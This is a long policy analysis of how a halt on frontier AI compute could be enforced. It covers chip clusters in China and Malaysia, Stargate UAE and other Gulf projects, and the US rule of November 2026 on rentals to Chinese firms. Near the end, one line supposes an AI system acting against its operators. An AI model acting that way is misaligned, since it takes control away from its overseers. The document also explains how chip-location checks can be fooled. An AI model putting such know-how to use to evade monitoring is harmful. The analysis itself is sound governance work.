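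The owners have several reasons to keep quiet. Declaring a chip could provide evidence for an American prosecution, expose the supplier or put the buyer on a US blacklist. The owner might also have broken Chinese import rules, or expect officials to confiscate the hardware because Beijing prefers domestic chips. Local officials who attracted a data centre to their city may not want to investigate it either. A promise of immunity, with no confiscation and no sharing of names with Washington, would remove much of the risk of coming forward, but would also make it harder for Washington to check that the chips had stopped running.

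Beijing probably knows about most of the large clusters, or could find them within a week or two. It probably doesn't know where many of the small ones are. The quickest way to find those may be to question the dealers, who can name their customers without admitting to a crime under Chinese law.

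## US companies' AI clusters in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The US government can easily find most of the chips that US companies use abroad, because the companies announce them. Halting their use may be harder, because some of the largest planned clusters are in Gulf monarchies that control the sites, will probably own many of the chips and have their own AI ambitions. The main example is Stargate UAE, which is under construction for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

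### What is running at Stargate UAE

OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, G42, announced Stargate UAE in May 2025. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt (GW) cluster of Nvidia GB300 systems, with the first 200 megawatts due to go live in 2026. The cluster is part of a 5 GW campus that President Trump and the UAE's president had unveiled a week earlier.

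None of it was running in mid-November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November, gives the current capacity as 0 MW and therefore 0 H100e. It expects two buildings to start up in December and the rest to follow over about a year:

200 MW (December 2026) ≈ 253,000 H100e

1,000 MW (about January 2028) ≈ 2,021,000 H100e

The first phase would have nearly three times the capacity of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Running at a third of its peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week. It would match the site in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the project's American sites, counted roughly 250,000 H100e. The full one-gigawatt cluster would have eight times the compute of the first phase but use only five times the power, presumably because the later buildings will use newer chips.

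These dates are uncertain. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site is a year old and shows two partly built halls. Its December estimate relies partly on the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late. According to The National (2025), the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, promised the first phase for the third quarter of 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave only "2026" as the date. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 MW for 2026, far more than the companies have announced. The embassy also quotes the Emirati ambassador confirming in May that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, but gives no number.

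### Who owns it and who operates it

G42 is building Stargate UAE through its data centre subsidiary, Khazna. G42 is also paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The companies' announcements don't name the owner of the land. The electricity will come from nuclear, solar and gas plants, and state-owned companies dominate Abu Dhabi's power system. The whole 5 GW campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

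OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner of the chips, but Oracle may own some of them, since it was among the American customers that received the first export licences for projects in the UAE. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a G42 press release, describes the cluster as one that G42 is building "for OpenAI". An Emirati company will therefore own the buildings and probably most of the chips, although people often call Stargate UAE an American cluster.

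G42 is very close to the Emirati state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. G42 also has American shareholders, including Microsoft, which has a seat on its board.

### Microsoft's chips and Humain's plans

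Microsoft already runs AI chips in the UAE. Microsoft disclosed in late 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there and had permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of GB300s. If Microsoft's conversion uses 8-bit speed, then at Epoch AI's ratio of six A100s to 1.9 H100e:

In place: 21,500 × 1.9 ÷ 6 ≈ 6,800 H100e

Licensed: 60,400 × 1.9 ÷ 6 ≈ 19,100 H100e

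Together that is about a tenth of Stargate UAE's first phase. A larger expansion may follow soon. Microsoft and G42 announced another 200 MW through Khazna, due to start coming online before the end of 2026, according to Zawya. If filled with recent AI chips, that capacity would add about 250,000 H100e, but some of it will be for ordinary cloud services.

In Saudi Arabia, most of the plans belong to Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It is going ahead with more than 6 GW of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In November 2025 it announced a 500 MW data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI. Deliveries look much smaller than these plans. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Humain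 received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and that some Saudi government services reportedly use them. Humain had given a figure of 600,000 chips over three years in a press release, but the US approval of November 2025 covered up to 35,000.

| | Announced or approved | Known to be in service |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW, about 253,000 H100e | None by mid-November 2026 |
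| Stargate UAE, complete | 1,000 MW, about 2 million H100e | None |
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | About 26,000 H100e | About 6,800 H100e in late 2025 |
| Microsoft and Khazna | 200 MW more | Unknown |
| Humain | 35,000 chips approved, over 6 GW planned | Some Blackwells, number unknown |

### What the US licences require

The UAE and the United States reached an outline agreement on chip sales in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the UAE campus's computing is reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved providers, and both governments committed to better checks on customers. The figure under discussion later rose to as many as 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). G42's 100,000 chips would equal about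 250,000 H100e a year, almost exactly the capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

The main safeguard was supposed to be that American companies would run the data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported a stricter condition from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, under which only data centres with approved American operators could run the chips. The first licences went to American customers, including Oracle, but not to G42, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025).

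A month later G42 got its own licence. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." One GB300 unit contains two Blackwell chips, so each company could buy about 87,500 H100e if Commerce counted chips, or about 175,000 if it counted units. Neither amount would have filled Stargate UAE's first phase.

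Commerce never published those requirements, and in January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged it to release them. Microsoft says its own licences include cybersecurity and national security conditions, but it hasn't published the text either. One of these licences could contain a clause that lets Washington order a shutdown, but there is no public evidence of one.

Washington also gets information about the clusters through an agreement between Microsoft and G42. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had developed with the US and UAE governments. It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, data protection and export controls. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, the agreement also gave Microsoft the right to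 audit how G42 used the technology.

In February 2026, G42 announced a "common operating picture" for the US chips in its data centres. The system is meant to verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and to track their workloads cryptographically. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that it was a voluntary pilot (The National, 2026). It may not have got very far. After a meeting in late March, the State Department said that G42's secure computing environment was already operational, but that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the operating picture (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). A finished version would be very useful in a halt because US officials could see within minutes whether the machines had stopped, though they couldn't use it to shut the machines down.

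In July 2026 the United States dropped most licensing requirements for advanced chip exports to the UAE. Under the BIS rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Emirati government can receive advanced chips without a licence, as can eight US companies (including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI) and their subsidiaries. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same exemption until 6 April 2027, by which time they must become US companies or apply again. Every end user must be on the approved list, and the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). Saudi Arabia got no such exemption, so Humain still needs licences.

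Just Security argues that the rule also removed limits on remote access from China, because Washington had set those limits in licences that the companies no longer need. The November 2026 rule on remote access should restore much of that protection against large Chinese customers.

No published text lets the US government order a cluster in the UAE to shut down. The July rule governs exports and re-exports of chips to the UAE and transfers within the country. When G42's approval expires, G42 will need new permission to receive more chips, but it can keep running the ones it has. The rule also doesn't require an American operator for chips that go to G42 or the Emirati government, although Lutnick had made that a condition nine months earlier.

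The US government could tighten the rule quickly, because export control rules are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment period. This one took effect four days before its publication. But a new licence requirement would mostly affect chips that had not yet arrived.

### Who could stop the cluster

Washington can act fastest through OpenAI, which uses the cluster. OpenAI's managers in San Francisco could end the company's computing jobs in Abu Dhabi within minutes of an order. The order would need a legal basis, as it would for a cluster in Texas. OpenAI's growing interests in the Gulf might lead it to argue for an exception. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes new agreements in Abu Dhabi and reported talks with regional funds about joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI would be very unlikely to defy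 its own government over these interests. The UAE can bargain with OpenAI over money and access, but it has no authority over the company's headquarters.

OpenAI and Oracle will also operate the cluster, so Washington could order them to shut down the servers and lock out every user. This would be more thorough than ending OpenAI's own jobs, but it may not last if G42 owns the hardware, because G42 could wipe the servers, install its own software and restart them. Skilled staff might need anywhere from days to a few months to do this, depending on how well the American operators had locked the machines. Abu Dhabi can order G42 to restart the servers at least as easily as Washington can give orders to OpenAI.

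Only the UAE has lawful physical control of the site. It could cut the grid supply, although the backup power that Emirati planners are adding to the campus would keep the servers running for some time afterwards. Officials could also go in and switch off the servers. Reuters' sources place Stargate UAE near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops, but the base gives the United States no right to enter a data centre, and sending soldiers into one would be an attack on a close partner.

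Nvidia could refuse to supply new chips and support if Washington told it to. This threat is strong while most of the project is unbuilt, because expanding from 200 MW to 1 GW needs about 1.8 million more H100e. Refusal would do little to stop the first phase once it was running. The threat would also be weaker during a halt than in an ordinary dispute, because a government told to leave its existing chips idle has less use for new ones.

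Both governments can interfere with the network, the UAE at the site and the United States at its own end of the connection. Cutting the lines would keep American users from reaching a model in Abu Dhabi, but local customers could still use it. Cutting them too early could also do harm, because the American operators would lose remote access before they had shut anything down. Washington would want OpenAI to stop the jobs and delete its model weights before the connection is cut.

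A US halt would be easier to enforce on Microsoft's chips than on Humain's, because Microsoft runs its chips itself and holds the licences. Where Humain runs its own chips for Saudi customers, Washington has no American user or operator to command and can exert influence only through licences and diplomacy. At a joint site with xAI, Washington could order xAI to stop, but Humain might still control the building and some of the hardware.

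### What the Iran war showed

Outsiders can also stop a data centre by destroying it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Just Security, Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

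Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in the two countries had been offline since early March. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Neither American ownership nor the host governments' control of the territory prevented a state with no legal authority over these data centres from disrupting them for more than six months.

That is weak support for enforcing a halt by force. A missile can disable a building without destroying every chip in it, and the attacker can't easily tell how many still work. The strikes also cut off ordinary cloud customers, so a government that wanted to stop only AI training would do a lot of unnecessary damage.

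Stargate UAE itself has apparently escaped attack so far. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming it as a potential target, with a map of the supposed site. Reuters' sources later confirmed the site's location, which had not been public. Work continued, and satellite images suggest progress, but the war has almost certainly slowed construction. Reuters' sources also said that the UAE now plans to spread most of the 5 GW campus across the country. It may put some data centres underground, and those holding the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned.

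Spreading out the campus would protect it from Iran but make a halt harder to verify. Analysts can quite easily count the cooling units on one huge desert site from satellite images. With a dozen smaller sites, some underground, Washington would depend more on G42's monitoring system or on inspectors.

The war may also reduce how much compute US companies put in the Gulf. In a model published in Just Security, connecting a 100 MW data centre before the war took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. If the war caused a six-month delay, raised construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10%, and added war insurance at 0.5% of the investment a year, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase of Stargate UAE will cost $7.6 billion, so insuring it at that rate would cost about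 $38 million a year.

### If Abu Dhabi wanted the machines to keep running

Suppose the US government orders a halt while Stargate UAE's first phase is running, and OpenAI complies within the hour. The UAE government objects because its ministries and the country's companies depend on the service, and because G42 has paid for hardware that now sits idle. The first phase's roughly 101,000 chips would normally earn about $230 million a month at the rate in Tencent's Osaka contract.

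The mildest response would be for G42 to offer the idle chips to another customer or use them itself. If G42 owned the chips and its contracts didn't forbid this, it would hardly count as seizure. A different user would then be running enough machines to train a frontier model, and Washington's order to OpenAI would not cover those machines.

If OpenAI or Oracle owned the chips, the Emirati government would have to seize them. The July rule exempts transfers within the UAE to Emirati government agencies, so a seizure might not breach the US licence requirement, although the general restrictions on dangerous uses would still apply. Washington could close this gap by changing the rule, but after a seizure it would be trying to recover machines inside another country.

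How much Abu Dhabi gained from a seizure would depend partly on what was stored on the servers. OpenAI's model weights would be the most valuable thing it could take. If OpenAI had encrypted them and kept the keys in the United States, a copy on disk would be useless, but a running model has its weights unencrypted somewhere in the hardware. A seizure quick enough to catch the model running could therefore be more dangerous than a slow one. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* found no evidence against claims that security at a G42 data centre matched normal US commercial standards, but left open whether such standards would be enough against a capable state. They were presumably not designed to protect a data centre from the state that hosts it.

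Even without OpenAI's weights, the first phase of Stargate UAE could run about 12,600 copies of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, at eight chips per copy. G42 could also train its own model, though according to Just Security, it has less talent than the big American companies.

The UAE could also switch the machines off when the US government wanted them on. A shutdown would help a halt, but in an ordinary dispute the ability to impose one would give the UAE leverage over OpenAI and its customers. That leverage would grow with the share of OpenAI's work done in Abu Dhabi. American officials might then hesitate to confront the UAE over other matters, including whether it was obeying a halt.

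All this seems unlikely in normal times. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and needs American military support even more since the Iranian strikes. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its own operations to win Microsoft's investment. During a halt, the UAE would probably agree if Washington stopped its own companies and asked Abu Dhabi to do the same, particularly if Washington paid for the lost rent. But Abu Dhabi might well delay for weeks while it negotiated if the halt was unpopular or looked temporary, or if other countries were ignoring it.

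### How much control Washington keeps

Supporters of the Gulf projects regard them as additional American capacity. The Middle East Institute, for example, argues that the United States must build AI infrastructure with partners abroad to stay ahead of China in total compute. On this view, American companies run the machines, American officials can monitor them, and the UAE depends on American suppliers. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. If the United States refused to sell, Gulf governments might turn to Chinese suppliers, and the United States would then have no say over their clusters.

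Critics say the clusters put frontier compute under another government's control. The Star reported that some US officials thought the May 2025 agreement lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions. Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule gave away most of Washington's control over the chips and got no visible new security commitments in return. It also points to President Trump's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoun. TNW reports that a company linked to the sheikh bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency venture shortly before Trump returned to office, but adds that there has been no finding of improper conduct. Helberg denied that the purchase had helped the UAE obtain chips.

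The supporters are right that Washington can stop American companies such as OpenAI from using the machines in Abu Dhabi almost as quickly as in Texas, but the critics are right that it has less control over the machines themselves. In Texas, the government could send marshals to keep the servers off, while in Abu Dhabi it would have to ask the UAE to do so. The monitoring system would help Washington notice a restart but not prevent one.

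Washington has the most leverage before the chips arrive, and most of Stargate UAE's chips have not arrived yet. G42's approval expires in April 2027, and TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If they sell, Washington could give orders to the probable owner of the chips as well as to their user, although Abu Dhabi would still control the site and the electricity supply. Washington could also make a shutdown clause a condition of a new approval. The clause would need to cover use of the chips by G42 and any later tenant, and let American inspectors stay on site until the halt ended.

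## The US licence rule on renting chips to Chinese firms

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre has needed a US licence if the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule is "interim final", which means it already has legal force, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department issued it without advance notice, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

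BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Treasury had been quarrelling over Megaspeed with the Commerce Department, which includes BIS. The treasury secretary had complained that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

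### What needs a licence

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, section 744.24. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives a Chinese company a significant volume of computing power. The same applies if the computing power goes to a company from Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

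In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to look. A dealer who sells 10,000 chips to a newly founded cloud company in southern Malaysia therefore takes a legal risk by not asking who will rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centres to check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. These checks would help in a halt, since Malaysian law doesn't oblige data centres to disclose their users.

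A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. The rule therefore covers ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. It also covers indirect access, such as renting through a middleman. BIS already used this test for purchases. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), the agency has required licences since November 2023 for chips sold to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and confirmed in May 2026 that it still did. The new rule extends the test from buying to renting. A start-up that moves its headquarters out of China, as Manus did, may fall outside the rule if it has no Chinese parent, even if most of its engineers and customers are Chinese.

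A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the data centre begins renting to Chinese companies after its chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. The law firm also notes that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content doesn't apply. Building an Nvidia chip into a Taiwanese server therefore doesn't exempt the chip from the rule.

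BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is generous to ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the world's largest recommender systems. The same chips can often train a language model, and a tenant could switch them to that use in hours. To rely on the exemption, an operator would have to know what its tenant is running, but cloud companies generally say they don't check.

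The rule also covers only exports and transfers abroad, so Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from China, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

### How many chips the threshold allows

A "significant" volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For the H100, at about 15,800 TPP per chip, that comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Nvidia sells the B200 in versions that perform between 4,500 and 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives 36,000 to 40,000 TPP per chip:

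12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips

Under the rule, an operator could rent a Chinese customer four GB200 racks, with 288 chips in total, but would need a licence to add a fifth rack. The leases that have attracted attention are far larger. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia is nearly eight times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is 120 times the threshold.

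The threshold is stricter than the corresponding allowance in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences that the new rule formally abolishes. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a licence exception. The two limits aren't quite comparable, because the old one applied to deliveries in a year and the new one applies to the computing power that Chinese customers can use.

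The threshold seems about right for a halt on training, because 760 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would need more than 14 months to repeat the estimated training run for Kimi K3. It is too high for a halt on running models, since the same chips could hold about 30 copies of K3.

To stop companies from avoiding the limit by splitting a lease, BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one operator rents a Chinese company 700 H100s at each of ten linked sites, the operator needs a licence. If ten unrelated operators each rent the company 700 H100s, each might stay under the threshold and not know about the other nine. The company would struggle to train one large model across chips scattered this way, but it could run nearly 300 copies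 of K3 on them.

BIS is less clear about how to count several small customers in one data centre. It refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold only under the second wording, which would count their chips together.

### Existing rentals and the five countries

An operator that was renting this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Anyone who carries on without one after that will "face future export restrictions", in BIS's words.

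A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as the supplier reports the transactions (monthly, according to Stan). Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian cloud company would need.

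The exclusion for American companies applies only to these five-country licences. Oracle still needs a licence under section 744.24 to supply ByteDance above the threshold. Section 744.24 also applies in Japan and Australia, where Tencent reportedly rents chips, although neither is among the five countries.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and blacklisting of the companies involved. These threats give host states a reason to enforce the rule themselves. Within two days of the rule's release, Malaysia told its data centres to comply.

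When BIS abolished the Diffusion Rule, it also removed a control on exporting some AI models' weights. This changed little in practice, because the government had never enforced the control. But a US company now has one fewer legal obstacle to copying a model's unreleased weights to a data centre abroad, which could make the model harder for Washington to halt later.

### The first three weeks

Suppliers and lenders acted well before the February deadline. Nvidia suspended shipments to four of the five countries, and lenders paused the loan for ByteDance's chips. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in the region they couldn't ship servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

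The rule gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive, according to Morrison Foerster. This means companies stopped deliveries more abruptly than the law required, presumably because the Nvidia scandal had made every shipment to the region look risky. The effects of the rule and the scandal are hard to separate.

In Malaysia, the immediate damage was to future projects. A property consultant told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not fled, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, speaking anonymously, guessed that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. The same source said operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity before the AI demand arrived, to lock in the price, and risked a penalty if they didn't use it.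 Some of the lost capacity may therefore never have had demand behind it.

Tencent gave the clearest account of the rule's effect on a Chinese developer. Its president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the company's next AI model would take longer to train, according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). He also said the rule "sets everyone back in China", CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports. Tencent executives said less computing power was available, both rented and self-built, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响* (2026).

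They said this on 18 November, a day before the rule took effect. Operators might already have cut off some customers, or Tencent might have been counting chips it no longer expected to receive. The second seems more likely because the rule gave existing rentals another three months. Tencent also had an incentive to blame Washington for any delay to its next model, but a company gains little by telling investors it is short of computing power.

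Alibaba warned more vaguely that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, but was still assessing the consequences, according to Chan (2026), *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba designs its own AI chips, and its chief executive had called the latest, the Zhenwu V900, the most powerful in China.

By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, four people told Reuters (*Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reports that Tencent was considering shifting up to half its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware. The companies may not carry out these plans, and Chinese chipmakers may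 not be able to fill all the orders. But Moonshot had already dropped its plan to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

The rule slows China's leading developers, which gives Beijing reason to resent it, but it also pushes them towards domestic chips, which Beijing had been trying to do for years. BIS released the rule during a fragile trade truce, on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. Because BIS reviews licences case by case, Washington could easily relax the rule as part of a trade deal without amending it. Beijing could also bargain with the controls on AI exports that it had drafted a month earlier.

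### What location software can do

Nvidia's plan to require location software from overseas buyers addresses diversion more than renting. A common method is to time messages. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

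maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres, which is consistent with a location in southern Malaysia. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A fast reply is good proof that the chip is near the server, but a slow one is poor evidence that it is far away, because congestion or a deliberate delay can slow any reply. The method also depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could reply from another machine.

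Such software could have narrowed the search for Megaspeed's missing chips to those that had stopped sending signals from Malaysia. But a chip stored in a warehouse sends no signal either, so a missing signal wouldn't prove that a smuggler had disconnected the chip from the internet. And software that Nvidia introduces now won't help find chips that smugglers have already taken to China, unless the owners install it.

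Location-checking software is much weaker against renting. ByteDance's chips in Malaysia would pass every check because they are at their declared location. The checks don't identify the customer or the job, so Washington would still need the operator's records.

Locating a chip also doesn't disable it. If a chip kept responding to location checks after a halt order, officials would know that it still had power and roughly where it was. They would then have to call the operator or the local police. Stopping the chip remotely would require a built-in off switch, which is far from ready. If Nvidia built one, many foreign buyers would probably see it as a reason to buy from someone else.

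### Whether BIS had the power

Export law gives BIS authority over the movement of goods, software and technology, but a chip in Malaysia doesn't move when a Chinese company rents it. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The firm thinks the new rule narrows that position considerably without overturning it.

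To get around the problem, BIS attached the licence to the chip instead of the rental. The legal basis for this is fairly strong for new deliveries, since governments have long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them. It is weaker for a data centre that already owns its chips and then signs a Chinese tenant. BIS can argue that the new use counts as a transfer, because its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change of end use.

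The argument is weakest for rentals that began before the rule, where nobody has shipped anything or changed its use. This may be why BIS threatens those operators with future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". An operator that accepted a Chinese tenant in 2025, when lawyers and officials generally considered such rentals legal, would have good reason to object.

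The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute by explicitly extending export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill, and the House has passed it. Lawler told Congress that physical export controls don't apply to remote access. A company challenging the rule could quote that as a sign that BIS lacked the power to issue it, although one congressman's opinion is weak evidence about a law from 2018. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

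ABC News describes related Senate bills that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips, let Congress review licences for sales to China, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

A court challenge would be difficult. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for contesting a regulation, so a company would have to show that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. Many of the operators most affected are also foreign companies that depend on Nvidia, and they may prefer not to sue the government that licenses its chips.

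### The case for and against the rule

BIS reasonably calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Restricting chip purchases does little to keep computing power from a customer who can still rent ten thousand chips. Tencent's expected delay suggests that renting mattered a great deal to Chinese developers and that they can't quickly replace it. The rule should also produce records of who rents what, which neither Washington nor the host states had before.

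Critics can point out that budgets are now moving to Chinese chipmakers, so a rule that slows Tencent's next model may also fund the chips for the one after it. The rule could also increase smuggling, because a company that can no longer rent Blackwells legally will pay a smuggler more for them. Much of the harm falls on Malaysia and its neighbours, although the contest is between two larger countries. Whether the rule is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how soon Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for training, and three weeks of evidence from late 2026 is too little to tell.

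If the rule ends offshore rentals, the move to domestic chips should make a halt ordered by Beijing easier to enforce but harder for Washington to check. Beijing can send inspectors to a Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia without asking anyone's permission. Washington has several ways to pressure the operator of an Nvidia cluster in Malaysia, but none of them works on the operator of the Huawei cluster.

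### As an emergency stop

The rule took effect unusually quickly, 21 days after the New York Times published its story about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang on 29 October. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal, but the government had been considering restrictions of this kind for years. Existing rentals can continue for another 90 days, until 111 days after the story was published. ByteDance's planned cluster could complete a very large training run within those 90 days.

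| Measure | What it stops | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and server makers halt shipments | New servers | Days |
| Banks stop lending | Clusters still waiting for finance | Days |
| BIS refuses a licence for an existing rental | The rental, if the operator wants more US chips | After 17 February 2027 |
| Washington orders a US operator to cut off a customer | The customer's jobs | Hours |
| The host state cuts the power | Everything at the site | Hours, allowing for backup generators |

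Only the last two measures would be fast enough if an AI system were acting against its operators. BIS has generally not interfered with machines that are already running. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that when BIS confirmed in May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences, it did not require data centres to stop using the chips they had or to cut off servicing.

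The threat of future restrictions also works much better on some operators than on others. Aolani expects 22,000 more chips in early 2027, so it has a lot to lose by defying BIS. An operator that has bought all the chips it wants can keep collecting rent. Tencent's reported contract in Osaka, for example, still has about 18 and a half months to run after the February deadline:

$406 million ÷ 36 months × 18.5 months ≈ $210 million

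The operator could recover much of that by finding another tenant, since chips are scarce. But it would have to choose between this rent and its future access to Nvidia, and it might take weeks to decide. Punishing an operator that chose the rent would take even longer. US officials have investigated Megaspeed for about two years without bringing charges.

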